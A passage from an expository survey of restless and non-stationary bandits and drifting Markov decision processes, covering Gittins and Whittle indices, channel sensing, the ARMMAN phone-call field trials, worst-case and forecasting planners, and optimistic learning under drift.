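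In another test with six arms and one breakpoint, arm 6 revealed only which two arms would be best afterwards. When its rewards were noisy, an agent that looked five rounds ahead adapted faster after the breakpoint than one that looked fewer rounds ahead. It could look past the breakpoint from round 46 on, so it had five chances to play arm 6, while an agent that looked one round ahead would have had only one. Song and colleagues describe a training method without this limit, but have not yet tested it.

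These environments all include a signal by design, and the network was trained on data from the same kind of environment it was tested in. A shop or news site would first have to find out whether any of its options reveals future demand.

### Less exploration or more

In the example with two arms and no memory, change removes the reason to explore. If one of the two pairs of means were drawn at random at the start and kept forever, the agent should find out which pair it had. When a new pair is drawn every round, the agent should just play arm 1. In the example with six arms, the agent has a reason to explore only because the environment changes. If the first half went on forever, the agent would have no use for arm 6.

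Playing arm 6 is a form of hedging. The agent knows that arm 6 is inferior for now and plays it to learn about the other arms as well, whereas an agent that re-tests an arm is checking whether that arm has improved. How much an optimal agent hedges in this way depends on how much it can learn about later rewards from today's. It may not need to hedge at all if the environment changes in every round, but several rounds of hedging can be worthwhile if there is a single predictable breakpoint.

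## Restless bandits: arms that change even when they are not chosen

In most of the bandits so far, playing an arm gives the agent information but does not change the arm. Restless bandits also cover problems where playing an arm changes it, such as servicing a machine or phoning a patient. Each arm is a small Markov decision process with its own state and two actions, active and passive. The agent can activate only a limited number of arms per round, but there is no penalty for switching between them. It usually knows the transition probabilities, so its main problem is to decide which arms it can leave passive for now.

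### Resting arms and the Gittins index

In the older model of Gittins and Jones, an arm keeps its state while the agent plays another. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6, while arm B gives 0 on its first play, 1 on each of the next three, and 0 after that. A greedy agent, which maximizes only its next reward, would play A forever.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, four plays of B are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44. A steady reward of m over the same four rounds would be worth 3.44m. The two are equal at m = 0.71, which is B's Gittins index. In general, the index of an arm in state s is

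G(s) = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards from playing the arm without interruption, and τ is the round at which the agent stops. The agent may choose τ in light of what it has seen.

Since 0.71 is more than 0.6, the agent should play B four times and then move to A, which will still pay 0.6. Gittins and Jones proved that always playing the arm with the highest index maximizes total discounted reward. Each index depends on one arm alone, so the agent never has to plan for all the arms jointly (Niño-Mora, 2023, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*).

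### Whittle's price for activity

Whittle's arms can also change while they wait, as the drifting arms of Slivkins and Upfal do, and the agent activates M of N arms in each round. Waiting can now make an arm better or worse, so the Gittins rule is no longer optimal in general. Joint planning quickly becomes impractical, since twenty arms with three states each have about 3.5 billion joint states. For long-run average reward, Whittle separated the arms in four steps:

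1. Relax the limit. Require M active arms per round only on average over the whole run. Every policy that keeps to the strict limit also satisfies this one, so the best relaxed policy earns at least as much as the best real one.
2. Replace the limit with a price λ for each activation. The agent then maximizes the long-run average of Σᵢ [rᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − λaᵢ], where aᵢ is 1 if arm i is active and 0 if it is passive.
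3. Split the problem. Nothing in this sum connects one arm to another, so the agent can solve N small problems separately.
4. For each state s of an arm, find the price W(s) at which acting and resting are equally good, given the best choices afterwards. This price is the Whittle index.

At the right λ, the relaxed policy activates every arm whose index exceeds λ, which makes M arms active on average. In the real problem, the agent activates the M arms with the highest indices, a heuristic that can be suboptimal. Whittle described λ as a subsidy for resting, which leads to the same choices.

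The method assumes that each arm is indexable, which means that as the price rises, the set of states in which the arm should rest grows from none to all of them and never loses a state.

The property can fail when acting now avoids more activity later. Suppose a machine is worthless without repair. One day of repair today would make it worth 10. If the owner waits, only a two-day overhaul will work, but it will make the machine worth 12. At a price of 1 per day of repair, waiting gives 12 − 2 = 10 and repairing today gives 9, so the owner should wait. At a price of 3, waiting gives 6 and repairing today gives 7, so the owner should repair today. At a price of 11, neither repair is worthwhile. Repairing today and leaving the machine alone today are equally good at two prices, 2 and 10, so no single number measures how urgent the repair is.

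Arms that change only when chosen are always indexable, and with discounting their Whittle index equals the Gittins index. For restless arms, researchers usually have to prove indexability separately for each model.

### Channels that switch between good and bad

A standard example is a radio user who can try one of several channels in each round and earns 1 if it is good. Suppose a good channel stays good with probability 0.8 and a bad one turns good with probability 0.2, whatever the user does. As with the headline that switched between hot and cold, the user's belief b that a channel is good moves toward 0.5 while the channel goes unobserved. After each round it becomes

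0.8b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.6b.

After a channel is last seen good, the belief that it is good is therefore 0.8, then 0.68, 0.61 and so on, while after it is last seen bad, the belief is 0.2, then 0.32, 0.39 and so on.

The greedy rule picks the channel with the highest belief. After a success, the current channel has belief 0.8, which no other can exceed, so the user stays. After a failure, it has belief 0.2, the lowest possible, so the user leaves. The user also left each of the other channels after a failure, and their beliefs have been rising since, so the channel unseen for longest has the highest belief. Once the user has tried every channel, the rule is to stay after a success and otherwise move to the channel unseen for longest.

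Zhao, Krishnamachari and Liu (2007), in *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access*, point out that the user can follow this rule without knowing the transition probabilities. The user only has to know that a good channel is more likely than a bad one to be good in the next round. If the probabilities drift but this remains true, the user can follow the same rule. In the example, the rule earns 0.5 per round with one channel, 0.65 with two and 0.71 with an unlimited number. Zhao and colleagues showed that the benefit of extra channels levels off at a geometric rate.

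*Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access* (Ahmad, Liu and colleagues, 2008) proves that the greedy rule is optimal for identical channels of this kind, for any number of channels and any horizon. The proof works backward from the last round. Suppose the user will be greedy from the next round on and must now choose between channels with beliefs x and y, where x is larger. Expected reward is linear in each belief, so the comparison reduces to the case where one channel is certainly good and the other is certainly bad. Playing the good one first earns 1 immediately. Playing the bad one first may leave the user better placed in the cycle of channels, but this advantage is worth at most 1. The proof shows this by comparing two users one position apart in the cycle. Each moves on only after a failure, so the user behind catches up by failing exactly once more than the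 other.

The user does re-test abandoned channels here, but not as a hedge, because the channel that most needs testing is also the most likely to give a reward.

### Where the greedy rule fails

The greedy rule can fail if channels tend to alternate, meaning that a bad channel is more likely than a good one to be good next. The user should then usually stay after a failure and leave after a success. Ahmad and colleagues proved that greedy choice is still optimal with two or three channels, or with a discount factor of at most 1/2, but found a counterexample with four channels. In their example, a bad channel turns good with probability 0.9, a good one stays good with probability 0.1, four rounds remain, and the channels' current probabilities of being good are 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Greedy play earns 2.4019 on average, while trying the 0.98 channel first and then playing greedily earns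 2.4030.

The second plan does better because after a failure the user knows of a channel that will be good with probability 0.9 in the next round. The user can then expect about 2.5 over the last three rounds, compared with only 1.4 after a success. Starting with the 0.98 channel lowers the expected reward in the first round by 0.01, but it also makes a failure 0.01 more likely, which raises the expected reward over the last three rounds by about 0.011.

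Greedy choice is also less reliable when the user can try several channels at once. *On the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-channel Opportunistic Access* (2011) finds greedy choice optimal in only a small subset of the cases where the user tries two channels per round. *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access* (2013) derives general conditions under which greedy choice is optimal for a user who senses several channels and may then use only some of them.

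A more common difficulty is that channels differ. Suppose the user has one channel of the first kind and a steady channel that always gives a reward of 0.6. After a failure on the first channel, the user's belief that it is good never rises above 0.5 without a new observation, so a greedy user stays with the steady channel forever.

The Whittle index includes the value of finding a good channel. When the user has not tried a channel for a long time, the belief that it is good is 0.5. If the channel is bad, the test takes one round and earns nothing. If it is good, the user earns 1 in that round and in four more on average before a failure, so the test lasts six rounds on average. Over both cases, a test takes 3.5 rounds on average and earns 2.5. Without discounting, the index is therefore 2.5/3.5 = 0.71, which is more than the 0.6 that the line earns, so the channel is worth testing. The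 best policy uses the line for four rounds after each failure and then tests the channel again, which earns 0.644 per round.

This is re-testing in the strict sense, since the user gives up expected reward in the round of the test. *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index* (Liu and Zhao, 2008) proves that two-state channels are indexable and derives formulas for the index. For identical channels, the index rises with the belief, so the index rule and the greedy rule make the same choices. In the paper's simulation with seven different channels, the index rule came close to the optimum, while the greedy rule fell well short.

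All these results assume that a failure proves the channel bad. Niño-Mora (2026), in *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback*, studied channels that sometimes fail even when they are good. The proof of indexability is incomplete for this model, but his numerical tests found no violations. The index rule usually beat the standard alternatives, often by a wide margin, although its reward was sometimes well below the upper bound from the relaxed problem.

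### Arms that get worse without attention

A failed channel recovers on its own when neglected. Machines and patients often get worse, and the agent can change their true state, as well as its own beliefs, by attending to them.

Suppose a health worker can phone one of two women each week to encourage her to listen to recorded health advice. Each week that a woman listens earns a reward of 1. The first woman listens next week with probability 1 if called and 0.6 if not, regardless of whether she listened this week. The second woman is listening now. Each week she continues with probability 1 if called and 0.9 if not, but once she stops, she never listens again, even if called.

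A greedy worker phones the first woman, because the call adds 0.4 to next week's expected listening, against 0.1 for the second. With γ = 0.9, the first woman's index is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, since the call has no effect beyond next week. For the second woman, the worker also has to count the later weeks. If she never receives a call, her expected discounted listening V, including this week, satisfies

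V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V,

so V is about 5.3. A call prevents a permanent loss with probability 0.1, and her index is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5.3 ≈ 0.47. The index rule therefore phones the second woman. From next week on, the two women's discounted listening adds up to 14.4 under the index rule and 13.3 under the greedy rule.

The index rule gives up 0.3 weeks of expected listening next week to keep a listener whom the worker could not win back later. This choice depends on the loss being permanent. If a call could win back a lost listener half the time, the second woman's index would drop to 0.16 while she was still listening, below the first woman's 0.36, and rise to 2.4 once she had stopped. The worker could then wait for her to stop before calling.

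Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) simulated mixtures of such people in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. Some occasionally missed messages but returned on their own, while others might never return once they stopped. The greedy rule did worse than phoning people at random, but the index rule did well for every mixture tested.

### Hard in general, easier with many arms

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control* that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, so an efficient exact method almost certainly does not exist. According to Niño-Mora, the problem remains this hard even when every transition is deterministic, so the difficulty comes from coordinating many arms under a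 shared limit rather than from uncertainty.

The shared limit matters less when there are many arms. Suppose the relaxed policy activates each arm independently with probability 0.1, and the real limit is 10% of the arms. With 10 arms, the number the policy activates typically differs from the limit by about 1, which is as large as the limit itself. With 10,000 arms, the limit is 1,000 and the typical difference is about 30, so the agent has to change the action for only about 0.3% of the arms to respect the limit.

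Weber and Weiss proved in *On an index policy for restless bandits* (1990) that the best real policy and the best relaxed policy earn the same per arm in the limit, as the number of arms grows and the share that can be active stays constant. This does not guarantee that Whittle's rule earns as much, but they showed that it does for identical indexable arms if the proportions of arms in each state, treated as a smooth flow, settle at the same equilibrium from any starting point. This condition always holds for arms with three states but can fail for those with more.

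Model predictive control avoids this condition. In each round, the agent plans for the next few rounds, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from the new states. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (Narasimha and Gast, 2025) applies this method to arms that may all be different, using a linear program to plan. Its variables are the probabilities of each state-action pair for each arm. The paper proves that with N arms and a long enough planning horizon, the average reward per arm falls short of the optimum by an amount of order 1/√N, if the effect of each arm's starting state fades quickly enough when the arm is left passive.

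In their simulations, planning five rounds ahead beat the best earlier algorithm in every case, including cases designed to defeat priority rules. With a horizon of one round, the method becomes a priority rule. At least in these examples, looking a few rounds ahead can capture most of the benefit of planning, but the agent has to solve a new linear program in every round.

Fu, Moran and Niño-Mora (2026), in *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits*, study groups of identical arms over a fixed number of rounds, where each arm may have more than two actions. They prove that as the groups grow, the probability that their policy falls short of the optimum per arm by more than a given amount shrinks exponentially. Their proof does not need a technical condition on the relaxed problem that earlier proofs of exponential convergence required and that often fails.

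### Phone calls to mothers in India

The example of the two women is based on a real problem at ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and ARMMAN's health workers can phone only a small share of them. Mate and colleagues treated each woman as a restless arm with two states, engaged and not engaged. A woman counted as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds.

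The researchers had too little data to estimate each woman's transition probabilities separately, so they sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters according to how their listening changed without calls. A statistical model then assigned each new woman to a cluster using her registration details, such as age and income. With 40 clusters and two states, the program needed only 80 index values.

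In April 2021, the researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three nearly equal groups and followed them for seven weeks. In the first group, health workers phoned an average of 225 women a week, chosen by the Whittle index. In the second, they phoned the same number in order of enrollment. In the third, they made no such calls. Women in all three groups could still request a call.

The researchers measured the effect by subtracting the number of engaged women in each week from the number at the start, then adding up these drops over the study.

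| | Total drops prevented | Reduction | p-value against no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | 622 | 32% | 0.044 |
| Order of enrollment | 101 | 5% | 0.74 |

The group without calls had 1,944 drops. Each call chosen by the index therefore added about 0.4 weeks of listening, compared with 0.06 for calls made in order of enrollment. The evidence that the index beat enrollment order is weaker than these figures suggest, because the direct comparison has a p-value of 0.098.

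In the first week, the index rule called only women who were not listening, while 64% of the calls made in order of enrollment went to such women. By the seventh week, 31% of the non-listeners called under the index rule were listening again, compared with 14% of those called in order of enrollment. The rule favored clusters in which a call was likely to bring women back, so its calls that week mostly served to recover lost listeners rather than keep current ones, even though about 48% of the women had less than a 20% chance of returning without a call in any given week.

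How well the Whittle index works depends on how its transition probabilities are estimated. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial with 9,000 women in three equal groups. Two groups each received 300 calls a week for six weeks, allocated by the Whittle index, and the third received none. For one group, the probabilities came from a model trained to predict transitions accurately. For the other, they came from a model trained by decision-focused learning, which adjusts the predictions to maximize the estimated listening that results from the calls. Compared with no calls, the first method reduced drops by 10% and the second by 31%.

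ARMMAN has used the system since April 2022, reaching more than 350,000 mothers. To find out whether more listening changed behavior, the researchers ran another randomized study with 34,453 women, first reported in *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta et al., 2025). They compared women who had received calls with women in the control group whom the algorithm would have chosen for calls. Interviewers who did not know each woman's group completed 1,554 interviews three months after the expected delivery date.

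The average score for still taking calcium pills was 0.31 with calls and 0.24 without (p = 0.041), and for knowing the baby's birth weight it was 0.84 with calls and 0.77 without (p = 0.008). For iron pills the scores were 0.28 and 0.23, a difference that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.098). The interviews also covered other health topics, but Verma and colleagues report results only for these three questions, so the p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

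None of the three field studies included a group chosen by the greedy rule. The studies support phoning women who are likely to respond, but the evidence that planning beyond the next week helps still comes from theory and simulations.

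## Planning when the transition probabilities drift

In a restless bandit, the arms change state, but the transition probabilities stay the same. If those probabilities also change, an agent can follow a sensible plan into a state that has become dangerous by the time it arrives. Every planner therefore has to assume something about the future probabilities, even if only that they will resemble the current ones.

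Suppose a boat has a cargo that is worth 10 on delivery. It can reach port in two days through a strait or in four days around a cape. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the cape route is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.6, and the strait would be worth 8.1 if the cargo always survived. The first day in the strait is safe, but the boat may lose its cargo on the second. The strait is the better route if the chance of loss tomorrow is below 19%. Four crews with different information and assumptions might reason as follows.

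| Planner | Chance of loss used for tomorrow | Value of the strait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 5%, the same as today | 7.7 | Strait |
| Forecasting | 30%, from a weather forecast | 5.7 | Cape |
| Belief-based | 17%, an average over calm and rough seas | 6.7 | Strait |
| Worst-case | 25%, if the chance can rise by 20 points a day | 6.1 | Cape |

### Assuming no change

A snapshot planner solves the ordinary equation for a stationary MDP, using today's rewards and transition probabilities for every future step:

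V(s) = maxₐ [r_now(s, a) + γ Σ p_now(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Replanning corrects the planner's assumption one step at a time, which is enough if the agent can still change course. A crew that discovers rough water halfway through the strait has already lost a day.

Solving the equation afresh takes time, so an agent may want to reuse old calculations. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, score each action by a weighted average of its value in the old environment and a quick search in a model of the current one. They justify this with a bound. If rewards lie between −R and R, and the transition probabilities for each state and action change by at most η in total, the value of an action under optimal play changes by at most

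γηR/(1 − γ)².

This bound is useful only for tiny changes. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, values lie between −10 and 10. In one of the paper's examples, a move on a frozen lake that always succeeded now succeeds one time in three, so η is 4/3 and the bound is 120. The bound falls to 1 only if the change shifts about half a percentage point of probability. Old values may still be useful after larger changes, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

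### Planning with a forecast

A forecasting planner has a separate set of rewards and transition probabilities for each coming step. It starts at the end of the forecast, where it sets all values to zero, and works backward:

V_t(s) = maxₐ [r_t(s, a) + γ Σ p_t(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)].

This is the model predictive control used for restless bandits above, except that the dynamics change from step to step and the agent gets a new forecast each time it replans.

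How far ahead does the forecast have to reach? Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information*, answer this for total undiscounted reward. They compare the planner with one that knows the whole future and starts from the same state. If the forecast is exact for k steps, the regret over T steps is at most

T × D × c^⌊k/J⌋,

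where ⌊k/J⌋ is k/J rounded down. D is a version of the diameter, and the numbers J and c, with c below 1, describe how quickly the effects of the agent's starting state fade. The proof assumes that they fade under every policy, which the next section examines.

With D = 20, J = 5 and c = 1/2, the bound halves with every five additional steps of forecast. A 25-step forecast gives a bound of 0.6 per step, which is weak because rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 50 steps the bound is 0.02, and with 75 steps the total regret over a million steps is at most about 600. If the forecast length grows like the logarithm of T, the average loss vanishes however much the environment changes. The learners in earlier sections had only past data, so they needed a limit on the variation to achieve this.

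The weight of a forecast error in the bound shrinks exponentially with its distance into the future, so a longer forecast can still help if its errors grow more slowly than their weight shrinks. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated queue with three servers of very different speeds, planning ten steps ahead. Average regret only doubled when the variance of the forecast error grew to 40 times its initial size by the tenth step.

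In the queue, when traffic is light, jobs finish soonest if they wait for the fastest server. A forecasting planner that expects heavy traffic instead starts using the slow servers early to keep the queue short. Like a hedging agent, it gives up some performance under current conditions, but it prepares for one particular future. With exact forecasts of eight or more steps, it had lower regret than two standard rules that use no forecast. With shorter forecasts it did not reliably beat them, perhaps because it ignored the queue that would remain when the forecast ended. In a second simulation, of a charging station for electric cars, a planner that looked at least seven steps ahead did most of its charging while electricity was cheap.

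### Hidden modes that switch at known rates

Sometimes the agent has no forecast but knows the possible conditions and how often they change. In a hidden-mode MDP, which Lecarpentier and Rachelson trace to work by Choi and colleagues in 1999, the environment is always in one of several modes. Each mode m has its own transition probabilities p_m and rewards r_m, and the agent can't observe the mode directly. Its belief state b gives each mode a probability b(m), and the recursion is

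V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₘ b(m) [r_m(s, a) + γ Σ p_m(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′)].

To compute the new belief b′, the agent first raises the probability of the modes that made the observed move likely, then allows for a possible switch of mode before the next step.

Suppose the strait has a calm mode with a 5% chance of loss and a rough mode with a 50% chance, and it switches between them with probability 0.2 per day. A crew that is 90% sure the strait is calm today should give calm a probability of 0.74 tomorrow, by the same calculation as for the radio channels above. Its chance of loss in the strait tomorrow is then 17%, so it takes the strait. If it were only 80% sure, the chance would be just over 19%, and it would go around the cape.

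The recursion also accounts for what the agent will learn on the way. Suppose the second crew can see the strait's mode after the first day and turn back if the water is rough. If it turns back, it reaches port after six days, for a value of 5.3. Entering the strait is then worth 6.9 on average, so the crew should enter after all. A planner that only averaged the two modes would miss the benefit of being able to turn back.

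Because the belief can take infinitely many values, exact planning is practical only for small problems. Some methods therefore keep a separate model for each mode and replan when they detect a switch. These methods are a form of tracking, and their plans don't account for the chance of a switch until it happens.

### Assuming the most harmful change

A worst-case planner needs a limit on how fast the environment can change, but not a forecast or switching rates. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that the reward for any given transition changes by at most L_r per step. They also assume that the transition probabilities change by at most L_p per step in Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of probability that moves by how far it moves. If a glider's chance of reaching the intended cell falls by 0.3 because it may now land one cell to the side, the distance is 0.3. The distance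 would be 0.6 if the glider might land two cells to the side instead. Under this limit, the transition probabilities k steps from now can be at most kL_p away from today's.

The planner then assumes that an adversary chooses the dynamics within these limits:

V_t(s) = maxₐ min [R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V_{t+1}(s′)].

The minimum is over every expected reward R and every distribution p that the caps allow at step t. The planner searches a tree in which its own moves alternate with the adversary's, much as a chess program does.

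Two shortcuts keep the search manageable. The first limits how far the probabilities can drift from their current values by each future step, but ignores the limit on change between consecutive steps. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.5 now and this can change by at most 0.1 per step. The adversary may then use 0.8 three steps ahead and 0.1 four steps ahead, although no permitted environment could change that fast. This makes the planner more pessimistic than its assumptions require.

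The second shortcut is a formula that always shifts probability toward the single worst state. Lecarpentier and Rachelson present it as exact, but it can miss a more harmful change. Suppose a move leads to a state worth 0, a state worth −0.9 is at distance 1, and one worth −1 is at distance 10. With an allowance of 1, the adversary could move all the probability to the nearer state, for an expected value of −0.9. The formula moves only a tenth of it to the farther state, for an expected value of −0.1. Even with both shortcuts, the search grows quickly. With four actions and three outcomes for each, a tree six moves deep has about 3 million endpoints.

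### The bridge experiment

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested their planner on a small grid. The agent starts in the middle, with a goal on either side, and the goal on the right is closer. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and falling into a hole gives −1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. At first every move succeeds. Over time, moves to the left or right become more likely to carry the agent up or down instead, with a probability of up to 0.45 for each.

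Lecarpentier and Rachelson use a parameter ε to set which cells become slippery: only those on the left when ε is 0, only those on the right when ε is 1, and a linear balance in between. The snapshot planner and the worst-case planner are both given the current dynamics but not ε. The snapshot planner always starts toward the right, because that route is shorter and looks safe, while the worst-case planner always starts toward the left. A third planner is given exactly how the grid will change and maximizes expected return.

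The table gives each planner's average return, followed by its average over the worst 5% of episodes.

| Planner | Left slippery (ε = 0) | Both slippery (ε = 0.5) | Right slippery (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0.48 / −0.90 | −0.46 / −0.90 | −0.78 / −0.90 |
| Worst-case | −0.03 / −0.81 | −0.03 / −0.81 | 0.67 / 0.10 |
| True future known | 0.47 / −0.90 | −0.08 / −0.81 | 0.66 / −0.03 |

The planner given the grid's future changes performs best on average, apart from small differences that are probably due to chance. However, its worst episodes are worse than the worst-case planner's in two settings and equally bad in the third. Both planners face the same changing grid, but the first risks falling whenever that improves its average result. The worst-case planner's caution therefore comes from its objective rather than from the changes in the grid.

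However, the evidence about the worst episodes is thin, because the experiment had only 96 episodes and the worst 5% is about five at most. In the first column, −0.90 and −0.81 differ by one factor of 0.9, which suggests that the worst-case planner's bad episodes also ended in a hole, one move later. The gap in the last column is smaller than a single extra fall would produce. It is also unclear why any agent fell on the right-hand route when only the left side was slippery.

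Average returns are a stronger reason to go left. If the three settings are equally likely, the worst-case planner has an average return of about 0.20 and the snapshot planner about −0.25. An agent that cares only about average return but does not know ε should therefore also choose the longer route. If only the two extreme settings are possible, it should go right only if it thinks ε = 0 is at least about three times as likely as ε = 1. Uncertainty about the change can justify a precaution even without special concern for the worst case, at least when a fall is permanent.

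The cap in this experiment was also very loose. With L_p = 1 and distances counted in cells, the adversary can send the agent to the worst neighboring cell with certainty from two steps ahead, but the real chance of slipping to a given side never exceeds 0.45. A tighter cap might have made the planner less cautious.

### What the adversary knows

The worst case is worse when the adversary can observe more before it acts. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes three adversaries that may choose new transition probabilities in every round. Suppose an adversary chooses which of two spots has fish before each trip. If it can see where the boat is going, it puts the fish at the other spot, and the boat never catches anything. If it must choose before the crew does, a crew that tosses a coin catches fish on half its trips. In both cases the agent has an optimal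 policy that depends only on the current state, because past rounds reveal nothing it can rely on. If the adversary instead had to choose once and keep to its choice, the crew would know where the fish were after one trip. The third adversary is weaker still, because it must choose before it sees even the current state. It has to plan from its own belief state, and the agent's best policy may then vary from round to round. Lecarpentier and Rachelson's planner assumes the strongest adversary, which responds to both the state and the action. This assumption can make a planner too cautious, because weather does not respond to a boat's course.

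### Pessimism that fades with experience

Worst-case planning in this form stays equally cautious however much data the agent gathers. *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner that becomes less cautious as it gathers data. The dynamics change at a breakpoint, and the agent knows that something has changed but not what. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. A neural network predicts the result of each action and measures two kinds of uncertainty: how much its predictions would improve with more data, and how random the environment is.

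If both are low enough compared with the old model, the simulation draws the next state from the newly learned model. Otherwise it uses the worst state the move could lead to. The agent can therefore act boldly in the parts of the environment it has learned and carefully elsewhere.

Luo and colleagues first set the probability that a move succeeds to 0.7 and then changed it. Their test environments were a walk along a cliff, a frozen lake with holes, and a version of the bridge with an extra hole. Some of the average returns were as follows.

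| Environment and new success probability | Ordinary search, old model | Ordinary search, true current model | Worst-case search, true current model | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 0.4 | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Cliff, 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Frozen lake, 0.4 | −0.89 | −0.88 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Frozen lake, 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | −0.71 | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.64 |
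| Bridge, 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Adaptive search beat worst-case search in 16 of the 18 settings, even though only worst-case search knew the current dynamics. Computing time may explain part of the difference. Luo and colleagues limited worst-case search to three moves ahead because deeper searches took hours per decision. Even with that limit, it needed 20 to 25 seconds per decision, while adaptive search needed 4 to 7.

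Caution helped most where moves became less reliable and a safe route existed. When moves became perfectly reliable, ordinary search did much better, even with its outdated model. It also matched or beat adaptive search in four of the six settings on the bridge. Luo and colleagues explain that caution helps little there because no route is safe.

The frozen lake results also show a weakness in the search. With a success probability of 0.4, ordinary search earned an average return of −0.88 even though it used the current dynamics, while the cautious planners earned about 0.4. An exact planner with the same model would have averaged at least as much as the cautious planners. Their pessimism must have made up for errors in the search, at least in part, so these results don't show that an optimal agent should be equally pessimistic.

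Researchers have usually tested such planners on problems of their own, which makes results hard to compare. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *NS-Gym*, a common set of changing environments that includes the frozen lake, the cliff and the bridge, and used it to compare six approaches. The user chooses which parameter changes, when and by how much. The agent may receive no notice of a change, a bare alert, or an alert with the size of the change. It can also request a model for planning, but the model is always a stationary snapshot that leaves out future changes. This suits comparisons between snapshot and worst-case planners, but a forecasting planner would have to produce its own forecasts.

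### When to replan

The planners described so far recompute their plan at every step, but a robot with a small battery may not have enough energy for that. *When Should a Robot Replan?* (Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot that can make only a limited number of updates. In each update, the robot observes a move, re-estimates the transition probabilities and computes a new plan. Between updates, it follows the old plan without checking its position, assuming that every move had its most likely result.

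They derived a bound on the regret from such gaps and turned it into a score that the robot can compute as it goes. The score combines the time left in the task with how far the dynamics may have drifted since the last update, measured both over a single step and by the accumulated effect on the plan. The robot updates when the score passes a threshold, or when waiting longer would leave part of its budget unused.

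In simulations, a Mars rover had to cross a grid while its wheels slipped at changing rates. The table compares the average regret of this adaptive schedule and two simpler ones over 1,000 runs each.

| Pattern of change | Updates allowed | Adaptive | Evenly spaced | After enough drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One late burst | 2 | 1.91 | 4.93 | 3.87 |
| Regular waves | 3 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Alternating calm and change | 4 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
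| Three short bursts | 6 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The first update always comes at the start, so in the first row, with two updates, the rover could choose the timing of only one. Timing mattered most with two updates and much less with six. The adaptive schedule had the lowest regret in all eight settings tested. It placed 46% of its later updates in periods of rapid change, compared with 64% for schedules that responded to drift alone. A new plan is useful only if it changes what the rover does, and the best route may stay the same even after a large change in slipping.

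These simulations tested the method under favorable conditions. Musavi and colleagues gave the rover the true transition probabilities at each update and exact limits on the drift, and they used different versions of the score for different patterns of change. They warn that the adaptive schedule may do no better than an evenly spaced one if the limits are wrong.

They also flew a small quadrotor through 15 indoor layouts at each of three obstacle densities, with simulated wind and six updates per flight. Among dense obstacles, it reached the goal in 11 layouts with the adaptive schedule (averaging 0.47 collisions per layout), 10 when it updated after enough drift (0.60), and 8 with evenly spaced updates (0.87). With so few flights, the adaptive schedule's lead over the drift-based one could easily be due to chance. Without obstacles, the timing made little difference, and evenly spaced updates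 with a well-chosen starting point succeeded in all 15 layouts, one more than the adaptive schedule.

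## Learning in drifting decision processes and the assumption that moves can be undone

Most of the planners above know the current dynamics. An agent that doesn't has to estimate them from its own moves, and it can test an action only in a state where that action is available. For example, a boat has to sail south to learn about the southern ground. The standard method is to act on the most favorable dynamics consistent with the agent's data. This optimistic approach is the opposite of worst-case planning, and it is reasonable as long as the agent can get back when the dynamics turn out to be less favorable.

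### Acting on the most favorable plausible process

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, extend sliding-window UCB to MDPs. Their agent repeats four steps:

1. For each state and action, it averages the rewards and counts the next states it observed in the last W rounds.
2. It forms a set of plausible processes, which includes all rewards and transition probabilities within a margin of these estimates. With N recent observations of an action, the margin is proportional to 1/√N.
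3. It finds the process in this set with the highest long-run average reward.
4. It follows the best policy for that process, as if the process were permanent. It starts again after at most W rounds, or sooner if it has used some action as often since the last update as in the whole window before.

Suppose 70% of a boat's recent crossings succeeded and the margin is ten percentage points. The agent then plans as if 80% succeed. If crossing looks worthwhile at that rate, the agent tries it and uses the results to correct its estimate.

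To define regret, Cheung and colleagues take the best long-run average reward that an agent could earn if the process of round t lasted forever. They add this up over all rounds and subtract what the agent earns. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound is

D × (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) × S^(2/3) × A^(1/2) × T^(3/4).

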